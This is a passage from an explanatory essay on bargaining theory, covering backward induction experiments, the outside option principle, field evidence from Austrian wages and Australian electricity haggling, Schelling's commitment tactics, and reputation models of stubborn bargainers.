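Replacing the human opponent with a computer lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and the lessons lowered it by another 62. On these figures, limited foresight accounts for roughly 70 percent of the excess generosity, and fairness and the fear of offending account for the rest. Johnson and colleagues also attribute most of it to limited computation. Players might have guessed from the lessons what the experimenters wanted to see, but they could hardly have come so close to $1.25 without following the reasoning.

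This is evidence of skill in the strict sense, because the lessons changed nobody's position in the game. But when people who had learned backward induction bargained with people who hadn't, offers were only about halfway between $2.11 and $1.25, or around $1.68. A trained first player who offers $1.68 instead of $2.11 keeps 43 cents more, about half the gain the theory predicts. The first player can't get the other half unless the opponent sees why he should accept so little.

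People fail to reason backward even when the prizes are larger. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, studied more than 40 years of a contest on the American game show *The Price Is Right* that players can solve by reasoning backward. Contestants showed limited foresight, though their choices improved over the decades. Because the contest isn't a bargaining game, fairness has much less to do with their mistakes.

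### When an advantage in waiting pays

The result most damaging to the theory comes from a 1990 experiment on patience, described by Zwick and Mak. Eythan Weg and colleagues had people divide 60 Israeli shekels with no fixed limit on the number of rounds, and each player's money shrank at its own rate. Under Rubinstein's formula, the first player should get 91 percent when their discount factor is 0.9 and the second player's is 0.5, 18 percent when the factors are reversed, and 60 percent when both are 0.67.

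On average, the final offers were in the opposite order, with the patient first players getting the least. A model in which both players end up with equal amounts of money fit the offers much better. The players also showed no sign of learning to exploit their patience.

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year with 30 shekels and a fixed cost for each round. In one version, the cost was 0.1 for one player and 2.5 for the other. Here the theory makes a far more extreme prediction, that the player with the lower cost should get almost everything. As they gained experience, the lower-cost players generally did.

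Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to what a weak player can achieve by refusing offers. If the money shrinks by a percentage each round, he can keep refusing until both have practically nothing, which at least makes them equal. If each round has a fixed cost, every refusal puts him further behind. They also think people find it more legitimate to exploit a personal advantage, such as low costs, than one that comes from the rules, such as moving first.

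Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) tested unequal discount factors again in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Players adjusted their proposals in response to earlier agreements, roughly as people trying to earn more would, but they were also biased towards refusing unequal offers.

However, resistance to unequal offers depends on how much it costs. In a 1999 experiment by Rami Zwick and Xiao-Ping Chen, players divided 50 Hong Kong dollars, and each refusal cost one side between 0.5 and 5 dollars and the other between 10 and 14.5. In theory, only whose cost was lower should have mattered, but the players also responded to the amounts. The high-cost players made fewer self-defeating counteroffers when refusing cost them more, and more when it cost the other side more. They also gave up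 resisting as they gained experience, while the low-cost players' opening demands did not fall.

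## When does a better alternative get you a better deal?

So far the machine's owner has had only one person to sell to. Suppose a dealer now offers her 70, and the offer stays open while she bargains with the buyer. She and the buyer are equally patient, and without the dealer they would settle at 80. Does the dealer's offer get her more than 80?

One answer is that the buyer and seller split the difference. The dealer's offer raises the seller's reservation price from 60 to 70, and the midpoint between 70 and the buyer's limit of 100 is 85. If the dealer offered 90, the midpoint would be 95.

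A buyer who thinks it through may disagree, because the owner wouldn't sell to the dealer for 70 when she was going to get 80 from the buyer. If the dealer offered 90, she could credibly threaten to accept, but the buyer would only have to match that offer. Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option makes no difference unless it is worth more than its holder would have got anyway. If it is, the holder gets the value of the option and no more.

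| Dealer's offer | Price if they split the difference | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| 70 | 85 | 80 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 98 | 99 | 98 |

If they split the difference, the owner always gets half of any improvement in the dealer's offer. Under the outside option principle, she gets nothing from improvements until the offer reaches 80, and all of any improvement beyond that.

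### Adding a right to quit

The principle follows from a version of the game in which the owner and buyer take turns making offers. In this version, by Binmore and colleagues, either side can leave for its outside option just after refusing an offer. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. Without the dealer, the owner asks for about 81 on her turn, and the buyer offers about 79 on his.

Suppose it is the buyer's turn and the dealer is offering 70. If the owner refuses the buyer, she can sell to the dealer and gain 10 over keeping the machine, or wait a round and sell to the buyer for 81, a gain of 21 that is worth about 19 to her today. She would never choose the dealer, so the buyer still offers 79. When her turn comes, the buyer has no reason to accept a higher price than before, so she still asks for 81.

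If the dealer offers 90, she gains 30 by going to the dealer, well above 19. The buyer now has to offer 90 to keep her. When it is her turn, she can ask for slightly more, because if the buyer refuses, he will buy at 90 a round later. His gain of 10 would then be worth only 9 today, so he accepts any price up to 91. If the two can exchange offers quickly, the difference between 90 and 91 disappears.

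The more patient the owner is relative to the buyer, the better the dealer's offer has to be to raise her price. If she discounts the future at 5 percent a year and the buyer at 10, she gets 86.7 without any dealer, so an offer of 85 doesn't help her. If the rates are reversed, she gets only 73.3 without a dealer, and an offer of 75 raises the price to 75. The same rival offer therefore helps someone more if their bargaining position is otherwise weak.

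The value of negotiating skill also differs between the two rules. Suppose the owner becomes a better negotiator and her bargaining weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Without a dealer, this raises her price by 10. If the dealer offers 70, it raises her price by 7.5 when the two sides divide the gain over the dealer's offer according to their weights. Under the outside option principle, it still raises her price by 10, because an offer of 70 does not affect the price. If the dealer offers 90, the increase is 2.5 under the first rule and zero under the second, since the buyer pays exactly 90 at either weight.

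### Which rule fits which alternative?

Splitting the difference is the right rule when a side's alternative is what it gets while the talks go on, or what it would get if some outside event ended them. The outside option principle applies when a side can get its alternative only by choosing to leave.

The striker whose work is worth 1,000 a week to the firm and who gets 200 in strike pay settles at 600. A job elsewhere at 500 wouldn't change that, but one at 700 would raise her wage to 700. An economist who treated the 700 job as her disagreement payoff would predict a wage of 850.

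The same offer can lead to different prices. If the owner's main worry is that the buyer's budget will vanish, leaving her to sell to the dealer for 70, then 70 is her payoff after a breakdown and the price is 85. If the talks can end only when somebody walks out, the price is 80. To judge what a rival offer is worth, a negotiator therefore needs to consider how the talks might fail as well as how good the offer is.

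The principle is also sensitive to small changes in the rules. In the game above, a side can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues think this describes ordinary face-to-face bargaining. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a side can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. This version has several equilibria, and in some of them the buyer believes the owner when she says that 95 is her final price. Binmore and colleagues call it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options with another model.

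In some models, a better alternative leaves a negotiator worse off. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer wants the good. A buyer with a low valuation can show it by responding slowly. If the seller can sell on the open market instead, buyers have less scope to signal this way, and those with high valuations no longer always accept at once. Having the option therefore makes the seller worse off.

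*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) analyzes a group that divides something by vote and may break up if it fails to agree. When everyone must consent, members who would do better in a breakup get more. But when a majority is enough, doing better in a breakup can reduce what a member expects to get, probably because that member must be offered more to agree, so the others form a majority without them.

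### What happens in the laboratory?

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two rules against each other and found more support for the prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise leave.

Later experiments fit the theory less well. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the discount factors, outside options, risk of breakdown and first mover across 32 versions of the game. The results largely contradicted the exact predictions, and players often wasted money by failing to agree efficiently. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Still, behavior shifted in the predicted direction from one version to another, by between 48 and 88 percent of the predicted amount, depending on whose demands or payoffs are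 measured.

The most detailed measurements concern disagreement payoffs, which are what each side gets if there is no deal. The standard prediction is that the two sides split the difference. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave players randomly chosen fallbacks worth between 5 and 45 percent of the money they were dividing. Both players knew both fallbacks, but they responded to them only about half as much as predicted. Dislike of risk can't explain this in the usual models, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

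One possible objection is that people don't exploit an advantage they got by luck, so for *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks. The players spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string, and then bargained in pairs over £10. If they failed to agree, each kept what they had earned from the task. Some players got shorter strings, which made the fallbacks unequal. In about a quarter of pairs, one player had a fallback above £5.

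Some pairs played a game in which each player named a single demand at the same time. Others had two minutes to exchange as many offers as they liked. If one player's fallback rises by £1 and the other's falls by £1, splitting the difference should shift £1 from the second player to the first. The table shows how much actually shifted among pairs that reached agreement.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of offers |
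|---|---|---|
| Neither player can fall back on more than £5 | 25p | 68p |
| One player can fall back on more than £5 | 72p | 87p |
| Prediction | £1 | £1 |

Only the 87p is close enough to £1 that chance could plausibly explain the difference. Anbarci and Feltovich think the even split explains much of the pattern. It is an obvious agreement to reach, especially when the players have only one chance to make compatible demands. But a player who would get more than £5 without a deal would lose money by accepting it. When neither player had such an alternative, 54 percent of agreements in the one-demand game and 42 percent in the other were exactly even. When one player did, the figures fell to 5 and 8 percent.

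This looks only a little like the outside option principle, under which a fallback starts to matter once it beats the even split. The principle's usual justification doesn't apply, because nothing in these games shrinks while the players talk and both of them get their fallbacks if time runs out. The principle also can't explain why fallbacks of less than £5 moved the result by 68p. The players seem to have been drawn both to an even split of the money and to an even split of the gains.

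Some people go further and accept less than they could get by refusing. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe, one player had a fallback worth roughly 80 percent of the total. Many pairs still split the money evenly. The players bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more. In a follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer let some players win the better position in a game of skill and made clear that exploiting it was acceptable. On average, even those players got less from bargaining than their fallback was worth.

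An outside option may also do little because buyers misjudge future prices. The economists Chang and Kim compared buyers who could leave for an alternative with buyers who couldn't, and found no significant difference in buyers' or sellers' earnings. Some buyers seem to have turned down the current price because they were too optimistic about the next one.

### Wages and unemployment benefits

Laboratory experiments involve small stakes. Austria's four big reforms of unemployment benefits provide a much larger test. If an employee's alternative to a job is unemployment, higher benefits should improve the employee's bargaining position. Under the usual version of Nash's formula, each extra dollar of benefits would raise wages by 24 to 48 cents.

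Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, estimated the actual rise at less than 1 cent and ruled out a rise of more than 3 cents. Wages also didn't respond among the workers who ought to care most about benefits, including those with low wages and those likely to be unemployed for a long time.

The outside option principle can explain part of this. Most people with a job would rather keep it than live on benefits, even somewhat higher ones, so they can't credibly threaten to quit. However, Jäger and colleagues found the same result among people hired out of unemployment. These people may be drawing benefits while they discuss the job. That would make the benefits a disagreement payoff, and under either rule their wages should have risen. Perhaps many employers don't negotiate pay with each recruit. In that case the study is evidence that bargaining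 theory is a poor guide to these wages, but we can't use it to decide which theory of bargaining is right.

A rival job offer may still be useful, because an employee might actually take the other job. In Morris and colleagues' salary exercise, an extra $15,000 in a recruit's other job offer added about $4,500 to the agreed salary. Splitting the difference would have added $7,500. Under the outside option principle, the salary should hardly have risen, since the better offer paid about $85,000 and recruits with the worse offer were already settling at $84,670. The true effect may be smaller than $4,500, because more of the recruits with the better offer failed to reach a deal and so dropped out of the average, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Negotiators seem to give some weight to a rival offer even when, in theory, the employer could ignore it.

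### Calling the electricity company

Electricity is a good product for testing the effect of alternatives outside the laboratory, because every firm sells the same power. In Victoria, Australia, households can choose among 13 retailers, which advertise one set of prices and negotiate lower ones by phone. For *Price Discrimination by Negotiation*, Byrne, Martin and Nah (2022) hired 18 actors to pose as customers in 336 calls to 12 of the retailers. The actors worked from scripts, asked about the same kind of two-bedroom flat, and claimed the same electricity use.

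Each caller first asked for a quote, then mentioned a lower price available elsewhere and asked the retailer to do better. Some cited the best price on the government's comparison website, while others cited an even lower price that the researchers had obtained by haggling in trial calls.

Calling the retailer saved an average of 13 Australian dollars a year compared with its advertised price. After the caller mentioned the rival price, the saving was 40 dollars, or 4 percent of the bill. Retailers gave some discount in 93 percent of the negotiations. These sums are small, but so is the profit on a household's electricity. Byrne and colleagues calculate that a 4 percent discount would cut a typical retailer's margin from 11 percent to 8 percent.

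Callers who cited the lower rival price got lower offers, as one would expect if the alternative was the cause. The retailers also responded to clues about how easily a caller could go elsewhere. They quoted higher prices to people who had just moved to the city than to people thinking of switching from another firm. The new arrivals needed electricity and probably knew fewer prices. *Price Discrimination, Search, and Negotiation in an Oligopoly* (Byrne, Martin and Nah, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that customers could overcome this initial disadvantage by showing that they knew the market.

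This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers assigned the alternatives at random and everyone used much the same script. But the rival prices were available to every household in the area, including the many that never call. Before the experiment, customers on a government subsidy were paying about 4 percent more per unit than others. Byrne and colleagues found no sign that retailers deliberately charged subsidized callers more, and attribute the gap to poorer households being less likely to shop around and bargain. A rival's price on a website doesn't help customers who don't know about it or don't mention it. Mentioning it is a skill by the definition used here, though it doesn't take much talent.

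### Inventing an alternative

If mentioning a rival's price is enough, the owner might be tempted to make one up. People sometimes call an invented alternative a "phantom" BATNA. Under the outside option principle, a bluff helps her only if the price she claims is higher than the one she would get anyway. If she falsely claims that a dealer has offered 70, she still gets 80, even if the buyer believes her. If she claims 90 and he believes her, she gets 90.

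Suppose the buyer would be annoyed enough to leave for good if he caught the seller lying. She would then lose the 20 she could have gained by selling to him honestly at 80. A claim of 90 gains her an extra 10 if it works, so it is worth making only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A claim of 85 gains her an extra 5, so the chance must be below one in five. The bigger lie looks better on this arithmetic, but the buyer is also more likely to ask for proof of it.

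If the buyer would just go back to offering 80 instead of leaving, the owner has nothing to lose by lying. But then every owner would claim to have an offer of 90, and a sensible buyer would ignore the claim unless he could check it. Byrne and colleagues therefore assume in their model that a retailer can verify the price a customer cites. Their actors cited genuine prices, and retailers in this market watch their rivals' prices closely. Retailers can catch some other lies too. If a newcomer pretends to be switching from another firm, the retailer will find out once the paperwork starts. In the trial calls, staff wouldn't negotiate until the caller had given an address.

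The prices were real, but the customers were actors who weren't going to sign up with anybody, and they still got their discounts. A negotiator can apparently bluff successfully about being willing to leave, as long as the place she says she would go really exists. The experiment doesn't show how often a made-up price would have worked, or what the consequences would have been for a real customer who was caught.

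A bluff can also backfire when it is believed. If the owner claims an offer of 95 and the buyer's true limit is 93, he will walk away. She must then keep a machine worth 60 to her, or call him back and explain why she no longer has the other offer. Nearly half of the best-placed recruits in Morris and colleagues' second round failed to reach a deal, but they had another job to go to. A bluffer in the same position would have had no job, and a more convincing liar would have ended up that way more often.

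A seller who deals with the same buyer every year risks more by bluffing about a rival offer. If the buyer catches her once, he may not believe her when a dealer really offers 90, and she will have to prove the offer or sell to the dealer.

### Do alternatives fix most of the outcome?

In one sense, the players' alternatives determine most of the split. In the Aberdeen game with two minutes of offers, the better-placed players had an average of £4.30 to fall back on, and their opponents had £2.60. A deal that beat both fallbacks therefore had to give the better-placed player between £4.30 and £7.40, which ruled out more than two thirds of the possible ways to divide £10 before anybody made an offer. The average agreement gave the better-placed player £5.60, slightly below the £5.85 midpoint of that range.

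The better an outside option is, the more possible deals it rules out. A second buyer willing to pay 98 for the machine would leave the owner and the first buyer only 2 to bargain over, instead of 40.

The evidence is weaker on whether a better alternative moves the price within the range. It usually does in experiments and in the electricity market, but often by much less than half of the improvement in the alternative. In the Austrian labor market it had hardly any effect. Neither splitting the difference nor the outside option principle reliably predicts how much the price will move. For the machine, I think either could be off by a few thousand dollars, and a skilled negotiator might well make up a difference of that size.

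## What makes a refusal to yield believable, and what does it gain?

In Rubinstein's model, the buyer ignores the owner's announcement that she will never sell the machine for less than 95. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered how someone could persuade an opponent of such a claim, and answered that they could "make it true".

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, but not the book itself. He then spent five years on foreign aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it.

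Schelling's argument starts with a buyer and an owner who both prefer any price between 60 and 100 to no deal. Whatever price they are discussing, at least one of them would accept something worse, and the other knows it. The buyer will give way if he thinks the owner won't, but whether she gives way depends on what she expects from him. Schelling saw no way to settle the price by logic alone, but this circular reasoning ends if one side can no longer retreat and the other can see that.

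In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

The machine's owner could use the same trick to get 95, if the penalty for selling for less is large enough. With a penalty of 10, she would still rather sell for 80 and have 70 left than keep a machine worth 60. With a penalty of 35, she would refuse any price below 95, because the penalty would exceed her gain from the sale. The buyer then gains 5 by paying 95 and nothing by refusing. Compared with a price of 80, the commitment is worth 15 to the owner, while raising her bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.75 was worth only 10.

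Schelling noticed a weakness in this plan. The buyer can point out to the third party that if he pays 95, the third party will collect nothing, and then offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The commitment is safer if the third party is hard to reach, or if the owner has made bets with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

### What can hold a bargainer to a price

People rarely make bets like this. In most of Schelling's realistic examples, bargainers commit themselves through the people they answer to. Suppose a union leader wants a wage of $2 and expects the company to offer $1.60. He can tell the members that the company could easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. He then can't accept $1.60 without risking his job or a strike he no longer controls. National leaders can commit themselves in much the same way by stirring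 up public opinion, and a buyer's agent may have no authority to go above a fixed price.

A bargainer can also stake its reputation on refusing to yield. A union that deals with many companies can say that a concession to one would encourage the others to ask for the same, but a company with one plant and one union can't make that argument. The tactic works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final terms, so a side that can't use it may prefer to negotiate in secret.

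A refusal to yield is also more believable when there is a reason for stopping at a particular number. Schelling doubts that anyone could look firmly committed to a wage of $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. A union has a better chance of holding out for $2.07½ if it insists on matching the rise in the cost of living and that is the wage that would match it.

A bargainer can gain by lacking or giving up an option, which is what Schelling means when he writes that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining. A government that can't collect its own taxes may receive aid that a more capable one would not. An agency can spend its annual budget early in the year, so that its need for more money becomes too urgent to refuse. Inability can also protect people from pressure. Yale had a rule that instructors could not change a recorded grade, so students had little reason to threaten them.

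Most kinds of weakness don't help a bargainer, however. Weakness helps only when the other side can see that it prevents her from accepting worse terms. If an owner will go bankrupt next month unless she sells, the buyer can exploit her need to sell quickly.

Schelling also objected to the term "bargaining skill" if it implies that intelligence or talent for debate is always an advantage. He suggests that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm, articulate man would have more trouble convincing you that he meant it.

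### When both sides commit

Schelling imagines a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. If the owner and buyer know each other's limits, whoever speaks first gets nearly the whole surplus. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. The owner could then be committed to accepting no less than 95 and the buyer to paying no more than 65, so there would be no sale.

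The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this danger formally in 1982. Each side makes a demand before learning how much it would cost to back down. If the demands conflict, each learns its own cost but not the other's, then decides whether to stand firm. Crawford found that disagreement can occur even when both sides are rational. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) states that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of no deal.

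Suppose, in a simplified version of the machine example, that each side can try to commit to getting 30 of the surplus of 40, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of holding. If only one side's commitment holds, that side gets 30 and the other gets 10. If neither holds, they get 20 each, and if both hold, there is no deal.

If the buyer makes no attempt, the owner can expect to gain 23 by making one and 20 otherwise. If he does make one, she can expect 18.2 by trying too and 17 otherwise. She is better off trying whatever he does, and the same is true of him. So both try, 9 percent of sales fall through, and each expects 18.2 instead of the 20 they could expect if neither tried.

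Stronger commitments can be less dangerous because they give the other side more reason to yield. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of holding, an owner who knew the buyer was making one would expect 12 by staying flexible and only 7.2 by attempting her own. They would still risk deadlock if neither knew what the other was doing.

### Pretending to be stubborn

A bargainer may not need a bet or an audience to make her refusal believable if the other side suspects she is stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes a negotiation in which each side has a small chance of being someone who always makes the same demand and refuses anything less. Everyone else is rational but can imitate a stubborn person.

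Suppose the owner insists on 60 percent of the surplus, which means a price of 84, and the buyer also insists on 60 percent, which means a price of 76. Whoever gives in gains 16, and the other gains 24. Both discount the future at 10 percent a month. The buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the owner is stubborn, and the owner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the buyer is.

If the owner suggested a compromise at 80, she would show that she was only pretending to be stubborn, because a truly stubborn owner would never suggest it. The buyer, who might still be stubborn, could then wait for her to give in completely. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, revealing that you are rational amounts to accepting the other side's demand. The two are therefore in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

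To find out how long they wait, consider a rational owner who is deciding whether to give in now or a little later. Giving in now brings her 16, so waiting costs her 10 percent of 16, or 1.6, per month. In return, she has a chance of gaining an extra 8 if the buyer gives in first. If he gives in at a rate of λ per month, the cost and benefit of waiting are equal when

8 × λ = 1.6

so λ is 0.2. If he gave in any faster, she would always wait, and if he gave in more slowly, she would quit immediately. He has to keep her indifferent between the two, and she has to do the same for him. The example is symmetrical, so both give in at a rate of 0.2. In general,

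one side's rate of giving in = other side's discount rate × other side's gain from giving in ÷ other side's extra gain from winning

As time passes, more of the pretenders give in, so anyone still holding out is more likely to be stubborn. If owners give in at a rate of 0.2 a month, it would take 11.5 months for all the rational ones to do so, leaving only the stubborn 10 percent. At the same rate, it would take 23 months for buyers, only 1 percent of whom are stubborn.

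But these two times have to be the same. At 11.5 months, a rational buyer would give in at once, knowing that the owner was stubborn. A rational owner who foresaw this would not give in just before then, so she would not have been giving in at a steady rate.

The buyer therefore has to catch up by giving in immediately with a probability of 0.9. Out of 100 buyers, 90 would give in at once, and one of the remaining ten would be stubborn. Each side then has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, and if neither gives in, both probabilities reach 100 percent after 11.5 months.

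A rational owner can expect 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 16 = 23.2, or 58 percent of the surplus, while a rational buyer can expect 16, or 40 percent. Almost all the owner's advantage comes from the buyer giving in at the start, even though he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is pretending.

If both had a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, neither would give in at the start, and each could expect only 16. They would each get 20 by agreeing on 80 immediately, so their reputations for toughness would leave both worse off.

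### How much to demand

The owner gains more from her reputation if she chooses her demand well. The table shows her expected gain at four prices, calculated with Abreu and Gul's formulas. Whichever price she names, the buyer still insists on 76 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is stubborn.

| Price the owner insists on | Her expected gain if the buyer has a 1% chance of being stubborn | Her expected gain if he has a 10% chance |
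|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19.7 | 17.5 |
| 84 | 23.2 | 16 |
| 88 | 25.4 | 16 |
| 92 | 16 | 16 |

Against the less credible buyer, the owner gains another 2.2 by raising her demand from 84 to 88, but she loses her whole advantage if she raises it to 92. A buyer who gives in at 92 gets only 8, so he loses little by waiting. To keep him indifferent between giving in and waiting, she must give in more slowly, so it takes her longer to convince him that she is stubborn. The higher demand therefore makes her less credible, even though stubborn owners are just as common as before.

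Choosing 88 is a matter of skill, because it takes good judgment and doesn't require her to be any more credible. But if the buyer is as credible as she is, even the best price in the table brings her only 17.5. An owner with the more credible reputation gets more than that at any of the four prices except 92. (In the full model, the buyer can also choose his demand to suit hers, so these figures are only a guide to how much good judgment is worth.)

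### When stubborn people are rare

A 1 percent chance of stubbornness can matter so much because, as Abreu and Gul point out, a small initial suspicion can become a large one as the other side keeps refusing. They acknowledge that one could object to their theory because slight irrationality determines the outcome, just as slight impatience between offers does in Rubinstein's.

As stubborn people become rarer, it matters less that one side is more likely to be stubborn than the other. This is because the time a side needs to convince its opponent that it is stubborn depends on the logarithm of the initial chance that it is. If the two sides' chances are one in ten and one in a hundred, the less credible side needs twice as long. If they are one in a billion and one in ten billion, it needs only about 11 percent longer, even though the other side is still ten times as likely to be stubborn.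 The effect of differences in patience does not fade in the same way.

As stubbornness becomes rarer on both sides, patience therefore decides the split again. Abreu and Gul show that if stubborn people might make a wide range of demands, the delay also disappears, and the two sides split the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates. Rubinstein's model gives the same split when offers are frequent, but only if both sides must wait equally long to reply. Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on such details of the procedure.

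The prediction is very different if only one side might be stubborn. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that the other side then agrees to the stubborn demand almost immediately, as long as offers are frequent. If there was one chance in a thousand that the owner would never sell for less than 95, and the buyer was known to be rational, the price would be 95 even if the buyer was more patient. I doubt that many real buyers would give up 15 over so small a chance, but the result explains why a bargainer might not want to look perfectly reasonable.

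### A rival offer as a defense

Suppose the buyer insists on 72 and a dealer offers the owner 75. Under the outside option principle, an offer below 80 is useless to her, but it becomes valuable if the buyer might be stubborn. She would rather sell to the dealer for 75 than to the buyer for 72, so a rational buyer who pretends to be stubborn will lose the sale.

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, find that outside options can cancel out the effect of stubbornness. If each side would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, both reveal that they are rational as soon as they can. The result is similar if only one side has an outside option, or if the options may become available only later.

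The dealer's offer stops a rational buyer from using a reputation for stubbornness to push the price down to 72, but it still doesn't get the owner more than 80. It would not protect her from a buyer who insisted on 76, because she would still do better selling to him than to the dealer.

### Do people imitate stubborn bargainers?

Experimenters can test these theories by adding bargainers who always make the same demand and seeing whether other people copy them. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) did this in a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model. Each pair made one round of demands. If the demands were incompatible, the players repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in.

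Some people imitated the stubborn bargainers, and others opened by asking for only what a stubborn opponent would leave them. Both behaviors are broadly consistent with the theory, but players made aggressive demands more often and held out longer before agreeing than it predicts.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, let players change their demands during bargaining. In the four main versions of their experiment, 272 students in Norway and Denmark took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round. In two versions, each player had a 25 percent chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70 percent. In one version with robots and one without, players could also quit and take a third of the remaining money, slightly more than the 30 percent they would get by giving in to a robot.

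| | Opening demands above two thirds, no outside option | With an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Robots present | about 45% | 13% |
| No robots | 11% | 10% |

Among human players who had played three practice games, the outside option cut aggressive demands by about 32 percentage points when robots were present, much as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. Without robots, the option made almost no difference, probably because players had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand. Everyone had a button for demanding 70 percent, but few used it unless there were robots to imitate and no outside options.

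Heggedal and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 13 percent of the students were stubborn themselves. They kept making very high demands even though opponents with an outside option nearly always quit in response. Some of these students may just have been confused. But in the version with neither robots nor outside options, half of the students who opened by demanding more than two thirds did so again in round three, when they next had the chance.

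The outside options also reduced delay, but they didn't leave the players better off overall. In the version with robots, 18 percent of games between two humans ended with the second player quitting immediately. Most of these players were responding to greedy demands, but some turned down offers worth more than the outside option, apparently because they found the offers unfair. The money lost this way canceled out the gain from faster agreement.

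Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the theory only in part. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture summarizes studies of detailed records of offers, including some from eBay. The studies find substantial delay and disagreement, as the theory would suggest. But people compromise or fail to agree more often than they give in completely, and they often offer to split the difference. In Abreu and Gul's model, someone who makes that offer reveals that she isn't stubborn, and should soon have to accept the other side's terms. Real bargainers can evidently make such an offer without giving in completely.

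### Where skill comes in

Working out the best commitment is a skill. The owner has to choose a price the buyer can afford, find a penalty large enough to hold her to that price, and make sure the buyer learns of her commitment before he commits himself. Someone else could do nearly all this thinking for her.

It is harder for anyone else to make a seller's refusal to yield believable. If she relies on a penalty, she must really stand to lose the money. If she relies on her record, she must have refused bad offers before, when refusing was costly. If she relies on a reputation for stubbornness, it helps if she really is stubborn. Schelling writes that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. Good acting might make up some of the difference, but the buyer has good reason to watch for it.

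Skill may be more useful for getting around the other side's commitments. Suppose the buyer has told his board that he will never pay more than 76 for the machine. The owner could propose 76 for the machine and 8 for a service contract that costs her little. He can then pay 84 without obviously breaking his word. In Schelling's example, the sides in a wage dispute replace part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can easily convert into money. Schelling also advises helping an opponent explain why a concession is consistent with his earlier statements, so that conceding doesn't damage his reputation.

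The buyer can look for the same kind of loophole in the owner's commitment. If he sees that she has an easy excuse for selling below 95, he has less reason to believe she won't.

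## What is it worth to know the other side's limit?

So far, the machine's owner has mostly known that the buyer's limit was 100. Real sellers usually have to guess the limit, and much of negotiating skill lies in guessing well. To measure what a good guess is worth, suppose the machine is of no use to the owner, so she would rather sell it at any price than keep it. She knows only that the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $100,000.

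Suppose the owner names a price p and sticks to it. The buyer accepts if his value is above p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so she earns p × (1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 1/2, where she sells half the time and earns an average of 1/4. The buyer gains 1/8 on average. The machine is worth 1/2 to the average buyer and nothing to the owner, so a sale every time would have given them an average of 1/2 to share. The remaining 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 go without the machine.

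Now suppose she knows his value exactly and can make one final offer. She asks for slightly less than his value, and he accepts. She earns 1/2 on average, twice as much as before, and every sale goes through.

This works only if her offer is final. If the buyer can refuse and name his own price, and the two are equally patient, Rubinstein's model applies and they split his value evenly. She then earns 1/4 on average, the same as she got by naming a firm price without knowing his value.

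| Owner's average earnings | She can commit to a price | She can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| She knows his value | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| She doesn't know it | 1/4 | almost nothing |

Nobody reads a buyer perfectly, but a rough idea goes a long way. If the owner can commit and learns only whether his value is above or below 1/2, she can ask the higher group for 1/2, which they always pay, and the lower group for 1/4, which half of them pay. Her average earnings rise from 0.25 to 0.31. If she can place his value in the right quarter of the range, she earns 0.39, and in the right tenth, 0.45. That last figure captures about four fifths of what perfect knowledge would add. (Buyers can use the same kind of knowledge about sellers, which is why hospitals pay for data on the prices other hospitals get.)

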